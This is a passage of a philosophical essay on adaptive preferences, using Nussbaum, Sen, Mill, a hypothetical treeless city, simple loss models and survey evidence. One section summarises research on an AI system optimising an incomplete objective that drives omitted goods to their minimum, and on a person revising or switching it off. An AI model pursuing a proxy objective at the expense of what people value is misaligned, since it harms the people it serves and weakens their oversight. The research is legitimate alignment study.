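Nussbaum next replies that people who gain a central capability don't want to go back. Women who learn to read find it valuable and even delightful, and she thinks none of her stories about women in India could plausibly happen in reverse. Some women do return from paid work to a traditional life at home, or take up the veil again. She answers that declining to use an opportunity is different from wanting to abolish it. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil, but when a political lobby asked her to help make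 it compulsory, she vehemently opposed the idea.

Nature might do better on this test than Nussbaum allows. When she discusses the veil, she asks whether women who have lived both ways would deny the choice to everyone, but for nature she asks only whether people get used to living without much of it. A man who has moved happily from a village to a tower block might still vote against felling the last forest. If Nussbaum asked him the question she asks about the veil, his answer would count in favour of keeping nature on the list.

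However we phrase the question, only people who have known both conditions can answer it. In the city, there are fewer of them every year. A child of ten when the planning began is seventy after sixty years, and once her generation has died, nobody will be left to ask. The test will then give no result, and officials could easily mistake that for a negative result.

New judges would have to come from elsewhere, unless somebody decided to arrange for residents to live near a wood. In Nussbaum's stories, somebody had usually made this kind of effort, as the government did when it ran the programme in the villages. The test is therefore good at confirming the value of things that somebody already thinks worth supplying, but a good left off the list may have no such supporter.

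People using the test can also mistake a habit for a good, because a person who refuses to go back may have learned something or may simply dislike giving things up. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more when they have it than when they have only the option of buying it.

Nussbaum also replies that culture can't reshape people completely. To her, the desires for food, mobility, security, health and the use of reason seem fairly permanent, so a culture can blunt them but not remove them. She quotes the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument will convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. If she is right, the argument against revision fails for these goods, because people go on feeling the lack of them.

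This is probably the best reason to think no list could hide a shortage of food or safety for long. But those are also the goods someone writing a list is least likely to forget. Nussbaum doesn't include contact with nature among the desires that resist culture, and a desire for music may not belong there either.

Nussbaum is less hopeful about what people want for others. In Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti", a young husband loves his wife and sees that his family's cruelty is making her ill. He could save her by taking her away, but when his father shouts at him he does nothing, and she dies. She concludes that, in their relations with some other people, many of us are our habits, with no freer self underneath. This makes revision harder, because amending a list often means granting something to others. The grandmother may want woods all her life without her neighbours ever seeing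 that as a reason to build fewer flats.

### Judges who know both sides

Asking people who have tried both conditions is central to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's theory of pleasure. In *Utilitarianism*, he uses this test to decide which of two pleasures is better in kind. If almost everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers one, and not just because they feel they ought to, that one is more desirable. If the judges disagree, the majority decides. A fool who would rather be a satisfied fool than a dissatisfied Socrates is a poor judge because he knows only his own side of the question.

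Mill also requires that the judges be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and he thinks many people lose this ability. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which can die from "mere want of sustenance". In most young people it soon dies if their work and company give it no exercise. Mill says they then take up lesser pleasures because those are the only ones they can get, or the only ones they can still enjoy, not because they deliberately prefer them.

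On this view, an afternoon in a wood would not make the grandson a competent judge, and even the grandmother's brother may no longer be one.

Mill's condition can be abused. A lover of woods could dismiss every contented city-dweller as someone who had lost the capacity to enjoy woods, and then no evidence would count against her. An admirer of duelling could do the same. To prevent this, we would need some sign of a lost capacity besides the preference itself, such as whether people begin to enjoy woods after a year of regular visits. The same rule would have to apply to a forester who hates cities, since he may have lost the capacity to enjoy them.

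Deciding by majority becomes risky as the judges die off. A few people who have talked themselves out of liking the woods make little difference when thousands remember them, but if only the grandmother and her brother are left, and he has talked himself out of liking them, his vote cancels hers.

### Looking from a distance

Sen wants public discussion to cross borders because he doesn't expect the people inside a society to notice everything. He takes the idea from Adam Smith, who held that we can judge our own sentiments only by viewing them "at a certain distance", as other people would. Sen thinks outsiders may have something useful to say about the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban, and equally about capital punishment in the United States.

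Some critics believe that cultures differ too much for distant people to be useful. Sen answers that people within a culture also differ greatly, and that criticisms that seem foreign often match those of local dissenters. This is encouraging for the city, because a resident who grew up on a farm might be as useful as a foreigner.

Smith called the imagined observer the impartial spectator. In *Reasoning about Development*, Wells (2013) uses this spectator to judge whether a preference is adaptive. The spectator works out what another person feels, imagines what she would feel in that person's place while keeping her own knowledge, and compares the two. If she saw a man thank someone who had just mistreated him, she would suspect that something was wrong with the victim as well as the assailant. Wells treats a preference as adaptive if the spectator cannot go along with it. But he wants her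 to begin by assuming that the other person is competent and has reasons, and to revise her own standards if she finds they were mere prejudice.

People can use the same method on their own society. Smith compared the Chinese custom of binding women's feet, which Europeans condemned, with the European custom of making women wear corsets that disfigured them. But everyone builds the imagined spectator out of what they learned as children about praise and blame. Wells acknowledges that this spectator can never be entirely impartial, because she depends on the society she is meant to judge. Smith's argument about corsets also needed a foreign custom for comparison.

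Wells draws on Sen's account of mistakes that everyone in the same position would make. From the earth, the moon looks the same size as the sun, and anyone there with no knowledge of astronomy would agree. Sen calls this an "objective illusion". People who share it can discuss the moon for years without correcting themselves, unless one of them learns optics or hears from somebody who has looked from elsewhere. The residents' belief that their lives lack nothing could be an illusion of this kind.

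Outsiders who have lost the same good may not notice its absence, however far away they live. A delegation from another treeless city could travel a thousand miles without noticing that there were no trees. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill worried that this sort of sameness was spreading. He thought people usually notice the defects of their own way of life by meeting someone unlike themselves, and that education, commerce and better communications were making such meetings rarer. He wanted people to resist early because he thought that once they had gone without variety for a while, they would soon become unable to conceive of it.

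Mill used China as a warning, believing that it had stood still for thousands of years and could be improved only by foreigners. He was wrong about the history, and his mistake should make anyone hesitate before declaring that another society has stopped thinking. But his point about comparison doesn't depend on this example. Travellers could tell one another what they were missing if every city left out a different good, but travel would be little help if every city followed the same list.

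Stories can provide some of the missing distance by letting people picture a different life without leaving home. Wells describes *Taru*, a radio serial that All India Radio broadcast in the state of Bihar in 2002 and 2003. In one storyline, a little girl demands a birthday party like those her brothers have. Soon afterwards, reports of birthday parties for girls came in from all over the state.

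But the serial's writers already knew about birthday parties, and so did girls who had watched their brothers' parties. A serial about woods might do the same for the city if its writer had known a wood or read work by someone who had. Once nobody can tell or read such a story, residents can still imagine an impartial spectator, but she will know no more about woods than they do.

### Whether a good that nobody would miss is a good

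A sceptic may doubt that the city has lost anything. If the residents are content without woods and would never want them, insisting that woods are good for them seems odd. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what makes something good for a person.

On the simplest desire theory, things are good for people because they want them. Nussbaum examines a political version of this view, which treats all existing preferences as equal and adds them up. Its supporters want to respect people's choices and avoid imposing anything on them. They could object to felling the woods because the grandmother wanted to keep them. But once her generation had died, they would have to agree with the sceptic that nothing was missing from the list.

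That is hard to believe, because by the same reasoning almost any omission that people can get used to would be excusable. Planners who had left out education could complete their list by keeping it unchanged until nobody wanted schools. A desire theorist can accept this, but she must then say that waiting until people stop wanting a missing good fixes a list as well as adding the good would.

Nussbaum reports that few economists hold the simple view after thinking about it at length. John Harsanyi relies on a person's "true preferences", the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Woods could then be good for the grandson even though he doesn't miss them, as long as he would want them if he knew enough. The sceptic assumes that someone who doesn't miss a thing now wouldn't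 want it after learning what it was like.

Much depends on what counts as knowing enough. A list of facts about trees might leave the grandson indifferent, but he might care very much if he knew what it was like to grow up beside a wood. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive, or result from, careful reflection on the available information, free from pressure and from any appeal to values. Such reflection might rid the grandson of a fear of woods he had picked up from his neighbours, but it could not change his desires much more if little information about woods was available in the city.

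Nussbaum objects that theories of this kind depend on unstated values. Harsanyi excludes sadistic and malicious preferences. Brandt would discard attitudes that people get only from their culture, but these might include an aversion to cruelty or a love of nature. Somebody has to decide which conditions make a preference trustworthy, and in the city that person will have grown up without woods.

Objective theories reject the sceptic's assumption. Nussbaum quotes Sen's view that a person's inability to get the food she needs is important in itself, whether or not she is dissatisfied. She adds that it would still be important if somebody found a reliable way to adapt people to a very low standard of living. Thomas Scanlon thinks desire matters only because satisfying it may bring pleasure and because it may steer us towards things that are good for other reasons. On his view, the grandson could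 lack something good that nobody in the city would ever want.

The sceptic can grant that there could be a good nobody would miss and still ask for evidence that woods are one. Nussbaum has a similar complaint about Scanlon, who doesn't explain how he would justify a list of goods without referring to desire at all. An objective theorist can't answer by repeating that a good needn't be missed. She has to find evidence, such as what people come to want after long acquaintance with woods, or what earlier residents wrote about them. If she finds none, she should admit that the grandson may be perfectly well off where he is.

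## Formal models of how a loss goes unnoticed

The planners in the treeless city took sixty years to clear the woods. If they had felled every tree in one summer, people would probably have protested. Whether people object to a loss seems to depend on how fast it happens and how fast they get used to it, and a model can quantify both.

### An agent that works from an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) imagine a person who wants a robot to improve the world but cannot tell it everything she cares about. The robot stands for any AI system, though the mathematics would apply equally well to a planning department.

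The person cares about L attributes of the world, so a state of the world, s, is a string of L numbers, one for each attribute. Her utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. A cost function, C(s), does too, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so eventually raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot moves through possible states to maximize that objective. The J attributes correspond to the goods on a list, and the rest correspond to the omitted goods.

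If the world settles into a final state, every good the list leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, because if any woods were left, for example, the robot could still give up a few trees for a slightly higher score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility U is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective. As the system optimizes these two, total utility rises for a while and then falls. The highest possible utility is 20, with all four attributes at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity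 and well-being at zero, for a total utility of about 14.

This designer's losses stop when diversity and well-being reach zero. Utility can fall without limit if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility u, the states that are possible and at least as good as u must form a compact set. Roughly, a robot that pushes the world far enough in any direction must reach a state that is impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can bring this about, because each extra unit of a listed good adds less utility for the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted good must have a low enough floor, and a lower u requires a lower floor. The robot then eventually drives utility below u, whichever J attributes the person picked.

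The floor matters a great deal here because the amount of woods in a city cannot fall below zero. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) shows that, with a floor, optimizing a proxy can even leave people better off than they started. Suppose that utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and that resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximizes only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at its floor of 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 for people who began with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4, for people who began with 2 of each.

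Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although an incomplete objective can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition: every possible state in which some omitted good is at its minimum is worse than the present. If that holds, a robot with the incomplete objective will eventually make things worse than they are now. In the city's case, the condition holds if no amount of extra housing and clinics could make up for losing the last wood. Someone who thinks woods do people no good will say that some amount could, so the theorem can't settle whether the city has lost anything.

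Putting woods back on the list might not be enough to save them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything a person cares about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Some objectives that rise with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction are still highest when the customers aren't satisfied at all. The paper proves that such objectives exist but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to end up with one. Still, residents who add a missing good to a list also need to say how much it is worth.

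### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the person intervene after she has given the robot its first objective. At regular intervals, she looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off, which is deliberative revision by one person instead of a public.

It does not work with a robot that might wreck an omitted good for a tiny gain elsewhere. Her only safe move against such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted goods only as much as it must to increase listed ones.

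They then define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility that a little more of the attribute would add for the resources it would use. Suppose the person always lists the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. Near the current state, any rise in the robot's score will then be a rise in her utility too. Further off, her ranking may be out of date, so she has to review the list before the robot gets that far. If she does, every round leaves her better off, until the attributes at the top of her ranking are so evenly matched that she can no longer separate the best J from the next one.

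So she must see how much there is of everything, including things not on the list, and judge what a little more of each would be worth to her now. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the scarcer an omitted good becomes, the more strongly she wants it back. If revenue stands at 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, their sensitivities are about 0.07 and 0.5, and diversity goes straight back on the list.

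That depends on a utility function that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work, but we can add adaptation to their model. Suppose the designer comes to value each attribute in proportion to the level she is used to. Once she is used to the present levels, the perceived sensitivity of an attribute at level s is proportional to s × 1/(2s), which is the same for every attribute. Diversity at 1 then seems no more urgent to her than revenue at 7. In this model, a state is the best possible if the sensitivities are equal and the robot is using all the available resources. If the robot is doing so, the designer would conclude that her website could not be improved, and she would conclude the same about almost any other mixture of attributes once she got used to it.

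The proportional rule is invented, and real people may adapt much less than this. But even partial adaptation weakens the signal that updating depends on.

Neth doubts that people could follow the procedure even with fixed values. They would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and people who could do that would not need a simplified objective. Neth suggests a more modest approach called "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best objective they can write, stop when they notice that things are getting worse, and try to write a better one. They need only a general sense of whether life is improving. Neth warns that even this is hard to know, because an objective's effects may be slow to appear and the changes people notice may have other causes. Adaptation makes it harder still, since people judge whether things are getting worse by comparing them with what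 they take as normal.

One remedy is to require the robot to keep every omitted good at its present level. If its score also matches the value the person places on the listed goods, any rise in the score is a rise in the person's utility. This doesn't depend on anyone judging how things are going, so the woods would survive even if nobody missed them. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult.

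### How slowly a good must disappear

Hadfield-Menell later worked on models of people whose tastes do change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they see often. In the model, each time a recommender shows someone an item, her preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards it. In the simulations, a user who repeatedly sees the same item ends up with preferences that match it.

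A person's sense of what is normal may move in a similar way. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Write g for the level of an omitted good, r for the reference level and D = r − g for the felt lack. The reference level moves towards the current level at a rate a:

dr/dt = −aD.

If the good falls by v a year, the felt lack changes at the rate

dD/dt = v − aD.

People begin with what they are used to, so D starts at 0 and the solution is

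D(t) = (v/a)(1 − e^(−at)).

The felt lack rises towards a limit of v/a, at which people lower their standard each year by as much as the good declines.

Suppose the good starts at 100, a = 0.2, and people complain when the felt lack reaches 30. If planners remove 2 units a year, then v/a = 2/0.2 = 10. The felt lack therefore never exceeds 10, and after fifty years the good is gone without anyone having complained.

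If planners remove 20 units a year for five years, the felt lack rises toward v/a = 100, but the good runs out first. The felt lack passes 30 when e^(−0.2t) = 0.7, at about year 1.8, and reaches 100(1 − e^(−1)), or about 63, at the end of year 5. Nothing is then left to remove, so v = 0 and the felt lack fades as 63e^(−0.2(t−5)), falling below 30 at about year 8.7. When officials hold a review in year 10, the felt lack is about 23, so they hear no complaints and leave the list alone.

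| Year | Slow loss: level | Slow loss: felt lack | Fast loss: level | Fast loss: felt lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 3 | 60 | 33 |
| 5 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 63 |
| 10 | 80 | 9 | 0 | 23 |
| 25 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

People complain about the fast loss for almost seven years, so reviews every six years would be sure to catch it, but no schedule of reviews would catch the slow one. This is a problem for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react between one change and the next. In the felt-lack model, people don't react to slow change at all. With these numbers, planners could remove all 100 units without a complaint by spreading the loss evenly over more than sixteen years.

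The result depends heavily on a. If it were 0.05, people would begin to complain about the fifty-year loss in about year 28, with about 45 units left. Historical records give some idea of how fast reference levels move, but the speed may well differ between goods, and for hunger it is presumably close to zero.

### A minority who do not adapt

Suppose one resident in ten never adapts. For these people r stays at 100, so their felt lack equals everything the city has lost. In the slow case, their felt lack reaches 30 in year 15 and 100 in year 50.

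Whether this saves the good depends on how officials weigh complaints. If one complaint is enough to reopen the list, they learn of the loss in year 15, when 70 units remain. If they survey everyone and take the average, they get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 in year 50 and conclude that nothing is wrong. The minority would have to be about 22 percent of the population to raise that average to 30. If an amendment needs a majority, the minority must persuade people who feel a lack of no more than 10.

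In the fast case, the same minority raises the average in year 10 from 23 to about 31. A review that year would barely detect the loss, and one a few months later would miss it.

The minority may also shrink. If 2 percent of its members die or leave each year and nobody replaces them, it falls from 10 percent of the population to under 4 percent by year 50. Newcomers and children regard what they find as normal.

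This turnover lowers a population's reference level even if no individual ever adapts. Suppose that 2 percent of residents die each year, regardless of age, and that the children who replace them take the current level as normal. The average felt lack then follows the same equation with a = 0.02. In year 50 of the slow loss it is about 63, far above the level at which people complain. Turnover alone would therefore not hide this loss within fifty years, and it might hide only a much slower one.

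### What the felt-lack model leaves out

In the model, people compare the present only with their own past. Real people also compare themselves with neighbours, foreigners and characters in novels, and any of these can keep a reference level high. The model also leaves out discussion. One old woman who describes the woods at a meeting may remind others of what they had, which would raise their reference levels and make them complain too.

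The model assumes that people complain exactly when they feel a lack. But people can ask for something they don't miss because they judge it worth having, and resigned people may say nothing about a lack they feel keenly. Reference levels may also fall more slowly than they rise. If people keep comparing what they have with the best they ever had, they would notice a slow loss more easily than the equation implies.

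The felt lack does not measure harm either, because the numbers in the table would be the same if woods had never benefited anyone.

### A simulated town

Two researchers' groups of readers might reasonably object that an equation with one kind of good and one kind of person is too simple.

An agent-based model is somewhat less simple. It is a computer simulation in which many agents, each representing a person, follow fixed rules and change their surroundings.

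*An agent-based model of the extinction of experience* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Joye and Bolderdijk, 2025) tests an idea that Robert Pyle put forward in 1978. Pyle thought that people who seldom spend time in nature stop feeling connected to it, do less to protect it, and so have even less nature to spend time in.

The simulated town has 800 squares, some green and some grey, and 100 agents. Each agent has a connection to nature between 0 and 6, with a starting average of 4.88. On every turn the agents move, mostly at random, though the more connected ones are more likely to head for the nearest green square. An agent that lands on green has a 10 percent chance of gaining 0.148 in connection, and one that lands on grey has a 10 percent chance of losing 0.05. An agent above 5 may turn a grey square green, and an agent at 0 may turn a green square grey, but each can do either only once.

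Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues ran the simulation for 10,000 turns, thirty times for each starting amount of green space. When the town began 20 percent green, average connection fell to 0.46. When it began 25 percent green, connection ended at 4.47, and at 30 percent it rose to 5.61. They put the tipping point, below which connection collapses, between about 23 and 25 percent. Above it, connection holds up and green space expands.

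The land changes much less than the agents' attachment to it. In the town that began 20 percent green, almost 19 percent was still green at the end, when the agents had practically stopped caring about it. This is partly because each of the hundred agents can pave only one square, so together they can remove at most an eighth of the town's 800 squares. The simulation therefore better supports the claim that scarcity weakens attachment than the claim that weak attachment destroys the remaining woods.

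The threshold depends a lot on two numbers, the gain on green squares and the loss on grey ones. In a town that was 25 percent green, an agent wandering at random would gain about as much on green squares (0.25 × 0.148 = 0.037) as it lost on grey ones (0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375). Raising the loss on grey squares from 0.03 to 0.07 moved the threshold from 10 or 12 percent to more than 40 percent. Lowering the gain on green squares from 0.2 to 0.1 moved it from 16 percent to more than 40 percent.

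They had no data on how fast connection fades without nature, and they warn against reading 23 to 25 percent as a real threshold. The figure for the gain is also shaky, because it comes from a survey in England and measures how closely visits to nature and appreciation of nature are correlated, not how much a visit changes anyone. But the sharp change from one outcome to the other appeared in every variation.

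Residents of every town start out equally attached to nature, even in the town that is only 5 percent green. So the simulation is more like moving nature lovers into a town with little greenery than felling the woods around them over sixty years.

### Two centuries of nature words

*Modelling Nature Connectedness Within Environmental Systems* (Richardson, 2025) simulates a gradual loss of nature from 1800 to 2020. A hundred families live on a grid of 1,600 cells, which urbanizes at the same rate as the United States did, from 7.3 percent in 1810 to 82.7 percent in 2020. From 1970, some of the remaining natural cells also degrade, to match the decline in biodiversity.

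In this simulation, a person's connection to nature rises or falls each year with the number of natural cells nearby and the attention she pays to them, which depends on how connected she already is. A child's starting level depends on her parents' connection and the nature around the family home, with weights of 0.80 and 0.20 in the best fit.

Nobody surveyed people's feelings about nature in 1800, so Richardson used word counts as a substitute. He tracked 28 words, such as *river*, *meadow*, *blossom* and *twig*, in the books covered by Google's Ngram Viewer. Their use had fallen by about 61 percent by 1990, then recovered to 52 percent below the starting level by 2020. The trend had a correlation of 0.964 with one from British parliamentary debates. The simulation produced a 61.5 percent decline in connection, close to the largest fall in word use, but did not reproduce the recovery.

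Richardson then removed the yearly changes, so that people kept the level they were born with. The average error rose only from 0.0440 to 0.0459. He concludes that transmission from parents to children drove the decline, and that change within a lifetime added little.

That conclusion needs some care because Richardson compared the full version with one that had no change within a lifetime, but did not report a version with lifetime change and no inheritance. He also chose the parameters of both versions to fit the same curve, and many rules can fit a curve that mostly declines steadily. Richardson says the simulation may overstate the role of parents, because cultural and economic changes happened alongside urbanization.

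In Richardson's simulation, parents slow the loss, though "transmission from parents" could also suggest that they cause it. When he gave parents more weight, connection declined less, and when he cut their weight to 0.5, connection fell by more than 80 percent. The loss comes from the surroundings, and parents pass on whatever connection they have left.

The felt-lack model gives a similar result. Suppose again that no individual adapts and 2 percent of residents die each year, but that each child's reference level is 80 percent her parents' and 20 percent what she sees around her. The average reference level then moves at a rate of only 0.004, and the felt lack in year 50 of the slow loss is about 91 instead of 63. If families do hand down a sense of what is normal, the grandmother's stories could keep the woods on the agenda long after her death.

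The same inheritance makes recovery slow. In Richardson's projections to 2125, doubling people's access to nature by 2050 does not stop the decline. A roughly tenfold increase holds connection steady, and so does a programme that raises children's connection by 30 percent. Only the two together bring a lasting recovery, and most of it comes after 2050. He takes his results as support for the 23 percent threshold, because green space in his simulation fell to 16 percent. But the agreement is weak evidence, since that threshold can lie anywhere from about 10 to more than 40 percent.

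Word counts are uncertain evidence of how people feel. Writers may use *meadow* less because they care less about meadows, or because publishers are putting out more books on other subjects. The recovery since 1990 could reflect a fashion for nature writing. Even a real decline in connection to nature would not show that people had stopped missing it, since people can lose touch with something and regret it.

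In both simulations, a few plausible rules are enough to make attachment fade along with the thing itself, without anyone intending it. This doesn't show that people follow those rules, because other rules might produce the same curves. In Richardson's simulation, nobody can ask for the woods back, because the land follows the historical figures whatever people feel. Researchers have to talk to residents like the grandson to learn whether they feel a lack and whether they would say so.

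## Interviews and surveys of people who live without a good

Jayamma saw nothing wrong with her low pay at the brick kiln, where she had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. Nussbaum, who talked with her, reports that Jayamma thought this too was just how things were and didn't waste time wishing for anything else.

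Yet Jayamma firmly defended her bodily integrity, which Vasanti did not do during her years with her violent husband. Vasanti has since left him, and she and another woman, Kokila, now help battered women report their cases and press the police to act. A person can evidently adapt to lacking one good but not another. An interviewer who asked Jayamma only about violence would have found that she stood up for herself, and might never have learned about her wages.

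Nussbaum distinguishes two stages of awareness, which affect what a woman can tell an interviewer. A woman like Vasanti already knows that something is wrong, so if she trusts the interviewer she can say what hurts, even if she would never take it to the authorities. A woman like Jayamma has nothing to report because she doesn't yet see anything wrong.

Nussbaum also met a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until the government sent a consciousness-raising programme to their village. They had never known anything else, and they did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. After the programme, they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food, and washed more often. When Nussbaum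 asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

Nussbaum's account is good evidence that people can live with a serious lack without objecting to it, and that they can start objecting quite quickly. It is weaker evidence about what the women felt before the programme. Nussbaum met them afterwards, so her picture of their earlier contentment depends on what people remembered. The women answered in chorus, which may mean that they all agreed or that they had given the same answer to other visitors. She also had no similar village without a programme for comparison.

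The organisers also arrived already knowing that they would teach people about the need for clean water and enough food, and the women later complained about things the programme had covered. If the planners of the treeless city ran a programme like this, its organisers would teach from the city's own list. Residents might well complain about their clinics afterwards, but the programme would not have taught them anything about woods.

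### Wants that people keep to themselves

The philosopher Harriet Baber thinks Nussbaum has misdescribed women like Jayamma. A woman who accepts low pay because no one offers her more has not shown that she prefers low pay. If Jayamma's employer at the kiln offered her a man's wage, she would presumably take it. On this view, Jayamma wanted what most people want and made the best bargain she could.

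Nussbaum's description gives Baber some support. Jayamma knew that her pay would not change, and she could believe that without judging the pay fair. But Nussbaum also says that Jayamma had no sense of being wronged. Baber and Nussbaum may both be right, because Jayamma could have been glad of higher pay and still seen nothing wrong with the pay she got.

An interviewer can uncover wants of this sort fairly easily by asking a worker whether she would accept a better offer, because she knows what more money would mean for her. The grandson in the treeless city would reveal much less by answering a similar question, since he doesn't know what a wood would mean for him.

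Other people know what they want and hide it. The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were taking away much of the paid work poor villagers relied on. The poor treated rich farmers with respect in public but called them stingy in private, and some stole a little rice or deliberately worked slowly. Scott uses the term "hidden transcript" for what people say when the powerful cannot hear them. A visitor who saw only the villagers' public behavior might have mistaken their caution for adaptation to their position.

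It is hard to treat silence at a public meeting as evidence of contentment after reading Scott. But the villagers he studied had lost wages and charity within living memory, and they were silent because complaining was risky. Residents of the treeless city risk nothing by saying that they miss the woods, so if they keep quiet even among friends, fear is probably not the reason.

Khader warns against seeing adaptation where there is none, and her warnings apply to interviews like Nussbaum's, because an interviewer can mistake limits in a woman's circumstances for a lack of ambition. Conradie (2013), in *Can deliberate efforts to realise aspirations increase capabilities?*, studied poor women in Cape Town who tried to realise their aspirations with some outside help. They gained some capabilities, but structural constraints frustrated their hope of rising into a higher social class. Someone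 who saw only the outcome could easily have concluded that these women had never aimed higher.

An observer can also mistake a sensible trade-off for adaptation. A mother who gives her own food to her children may care more about their health than about hers, or she may expect that healthy children will be able to look after her later. In either case she could know that she is hungry.

### People who don't lack what others think they lack

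Many disabled people say that their lives are going well, and other people tend to treat this as a brave way of coping with a tragedy. Khader warns of observers who fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well, and disabled people often meet such observers.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that the capability approach leads theorists to wrongly dismiss the preferences of disabled people who are happy with their lives. If bodily health is on the list and a physical disability counts as a lack of it, a disabled person who is happy with her life prefers something worse than she could have had. A theorist who follows Nussbaum would call her preference adaptive and ignore it. Begon, in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), agrees that dismissing someone on that ground alone would be unjustified and insulting, but denies that capability theorists have to do so.

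Begon distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive preference". A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her interests. She would be better off if she dropped it and got what she then wanted, as a kidnap victim would be if she stopped wanting to stay with her captor and escaped. A preference is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what society owes people. A mother who goes hungry for her children's sake may be entirely rational, and her preference may serve her interests as well as anything could, but officials should not conclude from it that she is entitled to less food.

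The distinction also applies to omitted goods. The grandson's liking for the city may be a good guide to how he should live there but a poor guide to what belongs on the list. Officials can hold this view without calling him irrational or secretly miserable.

Theorists also have to allow that someone who says he lives well without a listed good may be right. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of being able to have a sexual life but forgoes one, with an asexual person, who thinks this opportunity unimportant and flourishes without it. If enough people sincerely say that they live well without something on the list, a theorist must either remove it or find a reason to distrust them. The second option is tempting because it lets the theorist keep the list unchanged.

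### Widows and widowers in 1944

Sen's best-known figures on adaptation come from a survey of health in India in 1944, just after the Great Bengal Famine. Begon reports that 48.5 percent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. Yet the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. Officials who distributed medical care according to complaints would have sent nearly all of it to the widowers.

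The comparison shows that complaints can badly mislead officials, even about health, but it doesn't show why the widows complained so little. They may have felt well, felt ill but thought it improper for a widow to say so, or judged their health against that of other widows in the same state. Some of the gap could also come from widowers exaggerating how ill they were after losing the person who looked after them.

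The figures also don't show that anyone's standards fell, because the survey recorded people's answers only once. To observe adaptation, researchers need earlier answers from the same people, or must at least compare people who have had a good for different lengths of time.

### What people hope for

Researchers can look for adaptation by asking young people what they want from life before they have had much chance to pursue it. Burchardt, in *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* (2009), analysed the educational and occupational hopes that people in Britain born in 1970 reported in a survey at sixteen. Those from poorer backgrounds were less likely to hope for further education or a professional job. According to LibreTexts, past deprivation also strongly influenced which of them left school, even among those who had the opportunity to stay on.

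When the same people were twenty-six, those who had set modest goals were more likely to have achieved them. A government that measured success by whether people reach their own goals would therefore have counted the young people it had served worst as successes. Burchardt concludes that we should look at the options people had when they formed their goals as well as those they had later.

This evidence doesn't prove that the less ambitious teenagers had adapted in any harmful sense. Burchardt acknowledges that young people, especially from lower social classes, may have other reasons for not valuing higher education. A boy who wants to work with his father and friends may have thought carefully about university and decided against it. But hopes follow deprivation so closely across the whole cohort that probably not every case is like his.

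Hopes can also rise within a generation. Burchardt's *The education and employment of disabled young people* compares its results with earlier research on people born in 1958. In that cohort, disabled teenagers were six times as likely as other teenagers to aim for semi-skilled or unskilled jobs. In the later cohorts Burchardt studied, disabled and non-disabled sixteen-year-olds had similar aspirations. About three-fifths of each group wanted to stay in education, and both groups expected the same earnings.

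The later generation's opportunities still fell short of its hopes. At twenty-six, 39 percent of the disabled people had jobs below the level they had aimed for, compared with 28 percent of the others, and they were nearly four times as likely to be out of work against their will. The gap in confidence and well-being between the two groups also widened as they moved into their twenties. These young people hadn't adapted to having fewer chances. They saw no reason to expect less than their classmates, who expected good jobs, whereas the grandson has no classmates who expect to have woods.

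*Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?* (Barr and Clark, 2010) examines how much people in a developing country think anyone needs to get by and to live well. Most surveys of this sort cover rich countries. People named higher sums if they or their neighbours had higher incomes, and those with more education thought more education was necessary.

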